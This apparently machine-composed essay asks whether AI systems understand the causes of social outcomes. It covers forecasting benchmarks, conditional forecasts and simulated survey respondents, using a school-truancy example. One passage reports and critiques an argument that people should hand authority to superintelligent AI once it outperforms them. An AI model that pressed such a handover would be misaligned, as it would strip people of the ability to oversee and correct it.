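# Trusting AI systems' claims to understand the causes of social outcomes when making collective decisions

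## What does it mean to say that an AI understands society better than people do?

Public bodies act on beliefs about causes. A legislature lengthens prison sentences because its members think longer sentences deter crime. A central bank raises interest rates to slow inflation, and a judge puts a family under supervision to keep the children safe. Many such beliefs have little evidence behind them, and experts often disagree about them. Some researchers and technology executives now hold that AI systems can supply better ones, or soon will. They mostly have in mind language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text. These systems answer questions in ordinary language and can do research with tools such as web search and statistical software.

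The claim that an AI "understands society better than people do" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Suppose a city council fines the parents of children who miss school without permission. Some councillors want to replace the fines with home visits, in which a worker asks the family what is keeping the child away and tries to sort it out. Staff ask a language model about the change, and it predicts that the visits will cut absence by 4 percentage points. If the pupils concerned now miss 12% of school days, the prediction implies that they would miss 8% under the new policy. In a 190-day school year, that is seven or eight more days in class for the average pupil.

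### Four claims

The weakest claim is that the model describes society well, meaning that it accurately answers questions such as which pupils miss school, how absence differs between districts, or what researchers have published on truancy. Much description consists of correlations. Two things correlate when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. The city's records might show that children from fined families miss more school than other children do. That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show whether fines work, since the council fines families because their children miss school.

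A model that forecasts well can predict roughly how much school absence there will be next spring. Correlations can be enough for this, as long as the old patterns hold. For example, registration for free school meals may help predict absence, but there is no reason to expect that removing families from the register would bring their children back to class.

The councillors have asked for a third thing, a prediction of what an intervention will change. A cause, in the sense that matters to them, is something that would change the outcome if it were changed. The visits cause better attendance if attendance is higher with them than it would have been without them. A claim about what attendance would have been without the visits is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Voters have to judge counterfactuals too. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes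 about the consequences of advanced AI, said in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that people who are worse off after a hurricane would vote more wisely if they could distinguish the damage the storm did from the damage a poor government response did.

The treatment effect is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it. Here, Y(1) is the share of days a pupil misses if the family gets visits, and Y(0) is the share the same pupil misses under fines. The effect on that pupil is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over all pupils. The model's answer means that this average is −4 percentage points.

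In any one year a family gets either visits or fines, so nobody can observe the difference for a single pupil. Comparing families who had visits with families who did not is risky, because the two groups may differ to begin with. Parents who agree to visits may be the ones who were about to solve the problem anyway, which would make the visits look effective even if they did nothing. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning families by chance. The council could take 2,000 families, choose 1,000 by lottery for visits and go on fining the rest. With groups that large, the lottery makes the two alike on average in everything else, including income, illness, distance from school and willingness to accept a visit. If one group then misses 8% of days and the other 12%, the council can attribute the gap to the visits, within a margin of error that statisticians can calculate.

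The strongest claim is that the model can explain why the visits work. The visitors may discover that a bus route has closed, or that a 13-year-old is looking after a sick parent. Or families may dislike having an official at the door and send the child to school to avoid another visit. The trial could show the same 4-point effect in either case. The reason matters when the council wants to change the scheme, for example by replacing the visits with cheaper phone calls, or when a city with good buses wants to copy it. People can have the third kind of knowledge without this one. Physicians prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

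Whether an AI understands society "better than people" also depends heavily on which people it is compared with. A model might beat the average councillor but lose to an economist who has spent a career on school attendance. Shulman compares AI with policymaking as it actually happens, politics included. He grants that AI answers to contested social questions may still not be very accurate in absolute terms, but argues that the judgments that now guide policy are poor. Where the evidence supports a probability of 70%, people with a stake in the matter tend to argue as though it were 100% or zero, so an unbiased 70% would be a large improvement.

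### Facts, values and who decides

Suppose the council has run its trial and the 4 points are real. It still has to decide whether to pay for the visits. Their effect is a question of fact, with a right answer even if nobody has found it yet, but how much a one-point change in absence is worth is a question of value. The visits might cost as much as the city's two youth clubs, and some parents will resent a stranger from the council in their kitchen more than they resented a fine. Two councillors can therefore agree on every figure and still vote differently. The two kinds of question are not completely separate, because somebody chose to measure absence rather than what the children learn or how frightened they are of school, and that choice already reflects a view about what matters.

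The council can use the model's answer in three ways. It can treat the answer as advice, in which case councillors look at the evidence behind the 4 points and make up their own minds. It can go further and defer to the model, adopting the figure because the model produced it, without being able to check the reasons for it. People often defer to doctors and structural engineers in this way, so deference is not odd in itself. Finally, the council can delegate the decision, for example by letting the system decide for each family whether it gets a visit or a fine, with no vote and no official involved.

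Whether an AI system understands society is a separate question from whether people should defer to it or delegate decisions to it. A council can defer to a model on the facts and still make the decision itself, and cities delegate to devices that understand nothing when they let timers run the traffic lights. So an argument that AI systems understand social causes does not by itself justify giving them power. That would require a further premise, of the kind that defenders of epistocracy (rule by those who are more likely to decide correctly) try to supply.

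### Who makes the strong claim

Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who studies forecasting, predicted in the University of Waterloo's *AI could replace humans in social science research* that language models would revolutionise forecasting, and that it would stop making sense for people to offer probabilities in serious policy debates without AI help. His prediction is only about forecasting and people working without AI, so a person and a model working together might still do best.

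Shulman goes much further. He expects AI to bring reliable knowledge to areas that people now treat as matters of subjective judgement, including social science, foreign affairs and the political results of legal or institutional manoeuvres. He works through the example of COVID-19, starting well before the first infection.

Before COVID-19, specialists knew that coronaviruses were a likely source of the next pandemic. An adviser that multiplied the yearly chance of a pandemic by its cost, which Shulman puts at more than $10 trillion for COVID-19, would have justified spending as much as $100 billion a year on prevention. Some of that money would have gone into surveillance that could detect a new pathogen among the first patients in Wuhan. Local officials there had reasons to play down bad news. Shulman supposes that with trusted AI advisers, China's leaders would have had a forecast of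 how an uncontrolled outbreak would affect their own standing, and local officials could have acted sensibly and defended their decisions by citing the system's recommendation. During containment, the adviser would assess whether a given contact-tracing scheme was sufficient and, if not, what to change.

Shulman makes a similar argument about the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was delayed. According to Shulman, a president with a credible forecast of how the delay would affect his chances of re-election would have overruled the agency. He thinks it would have been worth spending at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for mass production of vaccines in advance. He also thinks that challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have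 brought the vaccine forward by months. In his scenario, the adviser points out each committee and regulation that stood in the way.

Nearly all of this depends on the third claim, and a fair amount on the fourth. Shulman imagines the system specifying which person to replace or which rule to cancel, and what will follow if the government does so. The scenario is a persuasive picture of how valuable such an adviser would be. It is not evidence that anyone can build one, because Shulman chooses the moments with hindsight and gives the adviser the answer that now looks right each time.

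His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raises the possibility that some social questions have no knowable answer until somebody runs an experiment, however clever the system. Shulman replies that some people already do better than others on such questions, which suggests that skill at answering them exists. He adds that people understand disease and the economy far better than they did 200 years ago, and that AI will multiply the effort behind that progress many times over. This is a decent answer to someone who thinks society is unknowable in general, but a weaker one to the narrower worry that the effect of a particular untried policy may be impossible to know. Shulman concedes part of that worry. He notes that a developer can generate millions of games of Go for a system to learn from, but there has been only one history, and that even a superb macroeconomic forecaster would learn much more from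 billions of planets with different economies. He also makes the scheme conditional on rival parties being able to verify that the adviser is honest, and proposes ways they might test it.

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, uses a grander phrase for a milder idea. By "political superintelligence" Hall (2026), in *Building Political Superintelligence*, means tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions to see political reality more clearly and to act on what they see. He explicitly does not mean a system that solves politics. His comparison is with the printing press, which made information cheap, as AI may now make the analysis of information cheap. The proposal has three layers:

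- **Information.** Voters and governments get better analysis. Hall's precedent is a study by Snyder and Strömberg, who found that more intensive newspaper coverage in the United States went with better-informed voters and harder-working legislators.
- **Representation.** Each citizen gets an AI delegate that watches council and school-board meetings, files public comments and suggests how to vote. It might even serve as a policymaker alongside human supervisors.
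- **Governance.** Binding rules make these delegates answer to their users, where today the companies that build the models can alter them at will.

Hall says outright that many political problems come from conflicts of values which no amount of intelligence can undo. In the truancy case, his tools would give councillors and parents a better estimate of what the visits do, and leave them to fight about the youth clubs. He is also candid about how far there is to go. In one of his own experiments, a model's recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, until small changes in the wording of a proposal flipped them. (Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, a16z crypto and Forum AI.)

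The delegation form of the claim became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents reason that once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, and they compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Mills also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang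 of Meta have publicly objected to a handover. Amodei rejects the account. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes his reply that it is "absurd" to suggest he wants to surrender human free will, and that his essays constantly call for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI.

The comparison with cars supports the view less than it seems to. Cars make millions of countable trips, and almost everybody agrees that a crash is bad. A council may revise its truancy policy once in ten years, and its members disagree about what would count as success. The argument that AI systems have superior judgement also differs from resignation to AI rule. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a large AI laboratory who expects an AI to rule over humanity but does not prefer it. He fears extinction more, which is not evidence of what AI systems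 understand.

### Models as summaries of what people have written

The most direct challenge to the strong claim is that it rests on a mistake about what a language model is. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a great deal of detail about production into one number that buyers can use. Government statistics do something similar for a population. On this view, a large model does the same for written and pictured culture. It estimates which sequences of words are probable from a vast body of human text, and so lets its users draw on what other people have recorded. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

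Every such summary loses something. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the 2008 crisis was building. Farrell and colleagues expect that language models, because developers build them to work well on average, should be most accurate on situations that are common in the training data and least accurate on those that are rare or new. For example, Hall found that models advising left-wing voters in Japan recommended the Japanese Communist Party, apparently because they could read plenty of material from that party's website and very little from the established newspapers or the other parties. Crockett (2026) argues more generally that scientists who treat language models as oracles are under an "illusion of objectivity", since the output reflects the viewpoints of the engineers and of the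 people whose writing went into the training data.

Pardo-Guerra argues in *Machine Demons* (2026) that enthusiasm for a predictive science of society conflates two ideals. One is Laplace's universe, in which enough data and computing power yield exact prediction. The other is the "social physics" of Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century philosopher who wanted a science of society.

Farrell and colleagues base the social-technology view on how developers build the models, and they do not test any model on a causal question. They allow that an artificial system could in principle find things out for itself as people do, but they hold that in early 2025 all such systems were far from doing so and that larger models of the same design would not get there. Their claim about larger models looks less secure now. Mills reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced industry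 insiders that superintelligence is close, and new mathematics is hard to explain if models only summarise existing knowledge. But a computer can check a proof line by line, and no comparable check exists for a claim about truancy. Farrell and colleagues also leave open when the imperfections of large models are better or worse than those of human knowledge workers, so a model that only summarises could still give the council a better answer than its own staff would.

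If researchers have published good trials of schemes similar to the home visits, a faithful summary of their work may contain roughly the right figure, which would be useful to a council with no research department. If nobody has tried anything similar, the estimate of 4 points must come either from an understanding of why children miss school or from a plausible guess, and the councillors couldn't tell which from the sentence on their screen.

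## Does accurate forecasting show that a model understands causes?

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. He began collecting experts' economic and political predictions to see which came true. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) summarizes the results Tetlock published in 2005 as showing that the experts did barely better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Governments take advice from people like these, so the ordinary standard of political forecasting is low. Tetlock later identified a small group who did much better, whom he called superforecasters. Researchers now use them, or people chosen in a similar way, as the human competitors in most forecasting contests with AI. An AI system that matches superforecasters is probably well ahead of the typical expert on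 a government committee, although nobody has tested this directly.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, the score is (f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% and says so can expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average, while saying 100% would raise that to 0.20.

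Most people find squared probabilities hard to understand, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed an index from 0 to 100, equal to (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. When they wrote, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086, or 70.6 on the index, the same as someone who said 70.6% for everything that happened and 29.4% for everything that didn't. The index is not the percentage of correct answers, since a forecaster who said 51% each time the event happened and 49% each time it didn't would have leaned the right way on every question but would score 51.

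### The 2026 results

Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which publishes the index on ForecastBench, its running test of AI forecasters. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, software generates half of the questions from public data. One was whether there would be more riots than usual in the Philippines over a given month. The other half come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One of these was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date.

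In October 2025, the best language model on the ForecastBench leaderboard had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Nine months later, the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among the AI entries, with a p-value of 0.41. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, also too high to rule out a tie. The institute added that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

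Cassi's specialised system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, then has several models make forecasts and another model weigh their reasoning. In the autumn, Harford found that superforecasters scored 68.9 on the index and the best specialised AI systems scored 68.8. The ordinary human forecast scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. A councillor who typed a question into a standard chatbot would therefore have got a forecast roughly as accurate as the general public's. That may not last long, because Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

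Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another. The AI systems ("bots") answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus used a separate set of questions to choose the ten bots for the opposing team, so that luck on the shared questions could not get a bot selected.

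On a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). Zero is a tie, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
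| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 49% to something that happened when the professionals had given it 60%. They would score −0.26, the summer figure, if they gave it 59.8%. That figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) and has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would nearly always end up at least that far apart by chance. The teams may still differ, since a tournament of this size cannot detect a small difference. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bot team's score also depended heavily on which bots were included, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

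An AI has also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A cup has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck can affect the standings a lot, and the win is weaker evidence than it sounds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) likened cup standings to exhibition results, even though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts and whose system had come third in the spring.

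### The dispute over parity

*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, criticizes the ForecastBench result because the institute compared AI systems that improve every month with people who forecast once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone. Superforecasters normally argue with one another and revise their numbers as news comes in, and teams of them do better than individuals. The criticism of ForecastBench is fair, but it applies much less to the Metaculus tournaments, where the professionals were forecasting in 2026 and could read each other's comments, and where their lead still shrank to almost nothing. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public as of early December.

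The people of 2024 and the AI systems of 2026 also answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts each score for the difficulty of the questions, which it estimates for market questions from how far the market price was from the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated the market half of the benchmark and found that the superforecasters' published index on those questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed, because the newer questions in the pool were harder. Index figures from different months are therefore not comparable. Dominus also checked whether the human set had contained an unusual mix of near-certain and wide-open questions. Correcting for the mix moved the superforecasters' Brier score by only 0.0006, so it can't explain much of their 0.0173 margin over the market.

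Good Judgment also objects to the kind of questions used in ForecastBench. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, while ForecastBench's market questions have included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Dominus's figures partly support this objection, since the price on half of the market questions was already within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. A council deciding about truancy is in a position closer to that of Good Judgment's clients.

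The most important objection to treating accurate forecasts as evidence of causal understanding is that a model may be copying the market price. Entrants on ForecastBench's main table see this price when they forecast. Bastani and colleagues themselves found that GPT-4.5, then the leading model, mostly repeated it. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price it had been shown. A price reflects what many bettors believe, including their beliefs about causes, so a model that repeats it can be accurate without having any beliefs about causes itself.

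Dominus calculated that an entrant who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on the market questions in August 2026. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than this. The institute's own test models, which run on basic instructions, typically scored 68.1 when shown the price and 51.5 without it, which is close to what they would have scored by always answering 50%.

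The superforecasters, who scored 75.6, and Cassi's system, which scored 76.6, came closest to showing that they had added something beyond the market prices. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested, some of which would look good by luck. Dominus argues that this correction is too harsh for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is only partly convincing for Cassi, since the institute had singled it out for its high score. The objection about copying applies to the superforecasters as well, because they also saw market prices. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

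A Financial Times test, summarised by Good Judgment, shows the same dependence outside ForecastBench. An AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as well as the market, but no better. According to its written rationale for the April 2026 meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut while the market stayed in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but one meeting is thin evidence, and a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.0064, where 0 is perfect.

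Judging by these contests, the best AI systems probably now forecast public events about as well as the best people, at least over the short periods that tournaments cover. Metaculus provides the better evidence because people and bots faced the same questions there at the same time.

### Why an accurate forecaster may know little about causes

A barometer's needle drops before it rains, which makes it useful for predicting rain, but moving the needle by hand would not change the weather. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also tends to bring the rain. Similarly, a model could correctly predict a city's school absence for ten springs in a row from the previous year's figures and the course of the flu season. If no school in those records had ever tried home visits, the council could learn very little from the forecasts about whether home visits would reduce absence.

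Much of the skill that wins forecasting tournaments is of this kind. Metaculus's standard instructions to its own bots include the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for a tournament, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 ended in No. But a council thinking of replacing its fines wants to know what will happen if it ends the status quo.

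de Neufville thinks the main advantage of AI systems is the amount of research they can do. For one question, the system he works with read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the pope's travels. A government would be glad to have an assistant that could do this. Finding out where the pope plans to go, however, requires no theory of why popes travel.

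Forecasting skill is still some evidence of causal knowledge, because correlations tend to break down when circumstances change, and a forecaster who knows what produced them is more likely to anticipate this. If a model correctly predicted traffic in several cities in the months after each introduced a congestion charge, it would be hard to explain its success as extrapolation. Bastani and colleagues list causal reasoning among the skills that forecasting requires. But an overall score averages results on questions that require causal reasoning with results on questions about swimming records and petrol prices, so two systems could have the same score and differ greatly in how well they understand causes.

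Forecasters with excellent average scores also seem to do badly when an old pattern stops holding. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

### Asking about a policy directly

A better test would use two forecasts of the share of school days the council's pupils will miss next year, one if it adopts home visits and one if it keeps the fines. A model that forecasts 8% with home visits and 12% with fines seems to be estimating a treatment effect of −4 percentage points. Forecasters call these conditional forecasts, and several AI forecasting companies already sell them.

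Only one forecast in each pair can ever be scored, because the council will do only one of the two things. Prediction markets handle this by refunding bets whose condition isn't met. A researcher can test both kinds of forecast by asking about many cities, then scoring the first forecast in cities that adopt visits and the second in those that don't. But a model could get every scored forecast exactly right and still mislead the council.

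Imagine that 40 cities adopt visits and their pupils go on to miss 9% of days, while pupils in 60 other cities that keep fines miss 12%. The best possible conditional forecasts are 9% and 12%, a gap of 3 points in favour of visits. Now suppose the cities that chose visits were mostly prosperous ones with good buses, where pupils would have missed only 9.5% under fines. With Y(1) and Y(0) now standing for a whole city's absence rate, the gap splits into two parts:

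average Y(1) in adopting cities − average Y(0) in the others
= (9 − 9.5) + (9.5 − 12)
= −0.5 − 2.5
= −3 percentage points.

The visits account for half a point. The other 2.5 points are a difference that already existed between the two groups of cities. A council in a poor city that attributed all 3 points to visits would expect six times the improvement that the adopting cities got from them. The bias can also make a scheme that worked well look useless or harmful, for example if cities turned to visits because truancy was out of control.

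Better forecasters still have this problem, because they treat the condition itself as evidence. A city's adoption of home visits is evidence about its budget and politics, and using that evidence improves a forecaster's score. Alexander gives an example from national politics, in which someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The right answer may be yes even if voting for Democrats does not harm the economy, because a bad economy under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then continue.

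AI systems have so far had trouble even with plain conditional questions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Models have changed a great deal since, but the specialists Alexander consulted in November 2026 still believed AI was behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. The institute is preparing a new test. For now, the parity results cover only ordinary questions, and a council can't assume they extend to its own questions.

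A model can get closer to the causal question by conditioning its forecasts on more facts. It could compare cities that had the same income, bus service and absence rate last year, and that differ only in whether they adopt visits. Ten such yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. That is more than a human team would be willing to forecast, but an AI system could do it with a little more computing. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no study of how well it works. The method depends on including everything that affects both a city's choice and its absence rate. If the adopting cities also had unusually energetic head teachers and nobody listed that, the bias would remain.

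The Forecasting Research Institute is trying another approach with Freeciv, a computer game modelled on Civilization, in which players build rival states. Researchers can reload a saved game, change only one decision and play on, as many times as they like. They can then compare the decision's true effect with a model's forecast of it. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting a country, but according to Alexander, the idea is that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions may be similar in both, an assumption that the game can't be used to test.

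The clearest forecasting test for a real policy is to predict the result of a randomised trial. Before the council holds its lottery, it can ask the model how many percentage points will separate the two groups' attendance at the end of the year. The forecaster can't infer anything about a family from its place in the lottery, and the council can score the forecast when the attendance figures come in.

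## Can models predict what a policy will change?

Council staff can use a language model to predict the trial's result in two ways. They can describe the trial and ask for the result, or they can have the model answer as each parent in turn and run the whole experiment on these simulated parents before the real trial begins. Much of the research uses the second method, and its results are mixed.

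### An experiment on simulated people

A simulated respondent is a language model told to answer as a person fitting a given description would. The description can be quite detailed. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, based theirs on real participants in an experiment on climate attitudes. One describes a 39-year-old college-educated American man with conservative views on social issues, who owns a washing machine and a freezer and believes about half of climate scientists think people are changing the climate.

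With profiles like that for its own city, the council could proceed as follows:

1. Staff write profiles of 2,000 parents, with the same mix of incomes, family sizes and past absence as the real families.
2. In 1,000 runs they tell the model that the family faces a fine, and in the other 1,000 that a worker will visit.
3. In each run they ask how many school days the child will miss this year.
4. They average the answers in each group and subtract to get the predicted treatment effect, say −4 percentage points.
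5. The council holds its lottery with real families and compares the gap it finds with the 4 points.

A simulation can put the same parent through both conditions, which no trial can do, but the resulting Y(1) and Y(0) are both unverified predictions. All the evidence comes from the fifth step. To get a lot of it quickly, researchers run the first four steps on experiments that other people have already finished.

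### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer did this on a large scale in a 2026 *Nature* paper. They collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans in advance. Together the experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. In a typical survey experiment, people read one of several messages and then answer questions about what they think or intend to do. The team gave the same messages and questions to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and had it answer as a representative sample of Americans would.

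The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones, so the model tended to predict larger effects for the messages that worked better. It was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are hard to match because averaging many people's forecasts cancels out much of their individual error.

GPT-4's training data may have included some of the results, but recall of published findings cannot fully explain the correlation, which stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before the training data ended. Several models with downloadable weights also did well.

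The team also assembled 15 megastudies, in which researchers test many interventions against one another on the same outcome, with 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower for these studies, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. This could mean that the model is as good as the experts or that the experts predict these effects poorly, but the first reading matters more to a council deciding whom to ask. The council could also use both, since combining the model's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the paper.

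An earlier test shows how recent this ability is. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 researchers to forecast 24 effects from a study whose results were not yet public. The study examined how people judge men and women who get angry at work. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07 with the measured effects, which is close to useless. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4, the next generation of the model, and 0.87 for the researchers' pooled forecasts.

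The 0.89 makes both the model and the researchers look better at forecasting than they were. The participants had rated each angry person on six qualities, such as warmth, dominance and competence, and most of the variation in the effects was between these qualities. A forecaster would have scored well just by knowing that anger makes people look less warm and more dominant. The study was meant to test whether the angry person's gender mattered, but gender had little effect, and the researchers had overestimated it.

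Survey experiments are also about the easiest case for a language model, because the intervention is a piece of text, the outcome is an answer to a question, and only a few minutes pass between them. But most of what happens in a home visit is never written down, and the council wants to know about its effects over a whole school year.

### The right order and the wrong size

According to Bickley, GPT-4 ranked effects well but overestimated their size by a factor of about two on average. A correlation can't detect this overestimate, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

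Suppose the council is considering five programmes that each cost £200 per pupil, and it values each percentage point cut from a pupil's absence at £100. A programme then has to cut absence by 2 points to break even. The model predicts that home visits will cut it by 4 points, but the true effect is 1.5.

| Programme | Predicted cut in absence (points) | True cut (points) | Predicted gain per pupil | True gain per pupil |
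|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits | 4.0 | 1.5 | £200 | −£50 |
| Mentoring | 3.2 | 1.2 | £120 | −£80 |
| Text messages to parents | 2.4 | 0.9 | £40 | −£110 |
| Breakfast club | 1.6 | 0.6 | −£40 | −£140 |
| Attendance prizes | 0.8 | 0.3 | −£120 | −£170 |

The model has ranked all five programmes correctly, and the correlation between its predictions and the truth is exactly 1, but it has recommended three programmes that lose money. If the council adopts only the best of these three and offers visits to the families of 1,000 pupils, it will expect to gain £200,000 but will lose £50,000.

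Knowing that models like this one overestimate effects by a factor of two on average is not enough to tell the council whether home visits will break even. Halving the prediction gives 2 points, which is the break-even figure, but the actual effect is smaller and the scheme loses money. The factor of two is an average over hundreds of effects, so it may not be the right correction for a single programme. The model's ranking of programmes would be enough if the council had already committed the money to reducing absence and only had to pick a programme. A ranking is also enough for a health department that has to send one of five wordings of the same letter, all of which cost the same.

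Larger models still predict the size of effects poorly. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) used simulated participants to repeat 15 studies with 45 experimental conditions. Three frontier models and a smaller open one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, got the direction of the effect right about 80% of the time. Their errors in the size of the effect were very large, and larger for the frontier models than for the smaller one.

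Part of the reason is probably that simulated people are too alike. Researchers often state an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. Suppose home visits raise parents' trust in the school from 60 to 62 on a 100-point scale. If real parents' answers have a standard deviation of 20, *d* is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1, a small effect. If simulated parents' answers have a standard deviation of only 2, the same two-point rise gives a *d* of 1, which most social scientists would call large. In one of the 15 studies, each frontier model's simulated participants gave identical answers within each condition.

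The average error in *d* was between 1.25 and 3.9 for the frontier models and 0.8 for Qwen. A version named Chiron, trained specially to predict human behaviour, reduced the error to 0.22 and predicted the direction of the effect correctly 90.5% of the time. So the distortion isn't inherent in language models, although even 0.22 is larger than the whole effect of many real programmes.

A council might also want to know which families the visits help most, so that it can send its workers to them. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could predict such differences, using 108 combinations of a treatment and a characteristic of the respondents. The model didn't correctly identify any case in which a treatment worked better for some people than for others. It agreed with the human data in 91 of the combinations (84%), but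 in all 91 the characteristic made no significant difference.

Imitating particular people has worked no better so far. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins, simulated respondents modelled on specific individuals, did not reproduce those individuals' views.

### Why realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effects

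The council knows how much school its pupils miss under fines, so before its trial it can still check whether children in the simulated families miss about the same amount. Researchers often validate simulations this way, by comparing simulated answers with those of real people in similar circumstances. Li and Ji call this resemblance statistical realism, and they tested whether it indicates how accurate the simulated treatment effects are.

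There is a simple arithmetical reason to doubt it:

error in the effect = (simulated − real absence under visits) − (simulated − real absence under fines).

Suppose real pupils would miss 12% of school days under fines and 10.5% with visits, an effect of −1.5 points. One model predicts 22% and 20.5%. Both figures are 10 points too high, so the errors cancel out and the predicted effect is exactly right. Another model predicts 12% and 8%. Its first figure is correct, but its second is 2.5 points too low, so it predicts an effect of −4 points. The council can check only the figure for fines, so it would choose the second model.

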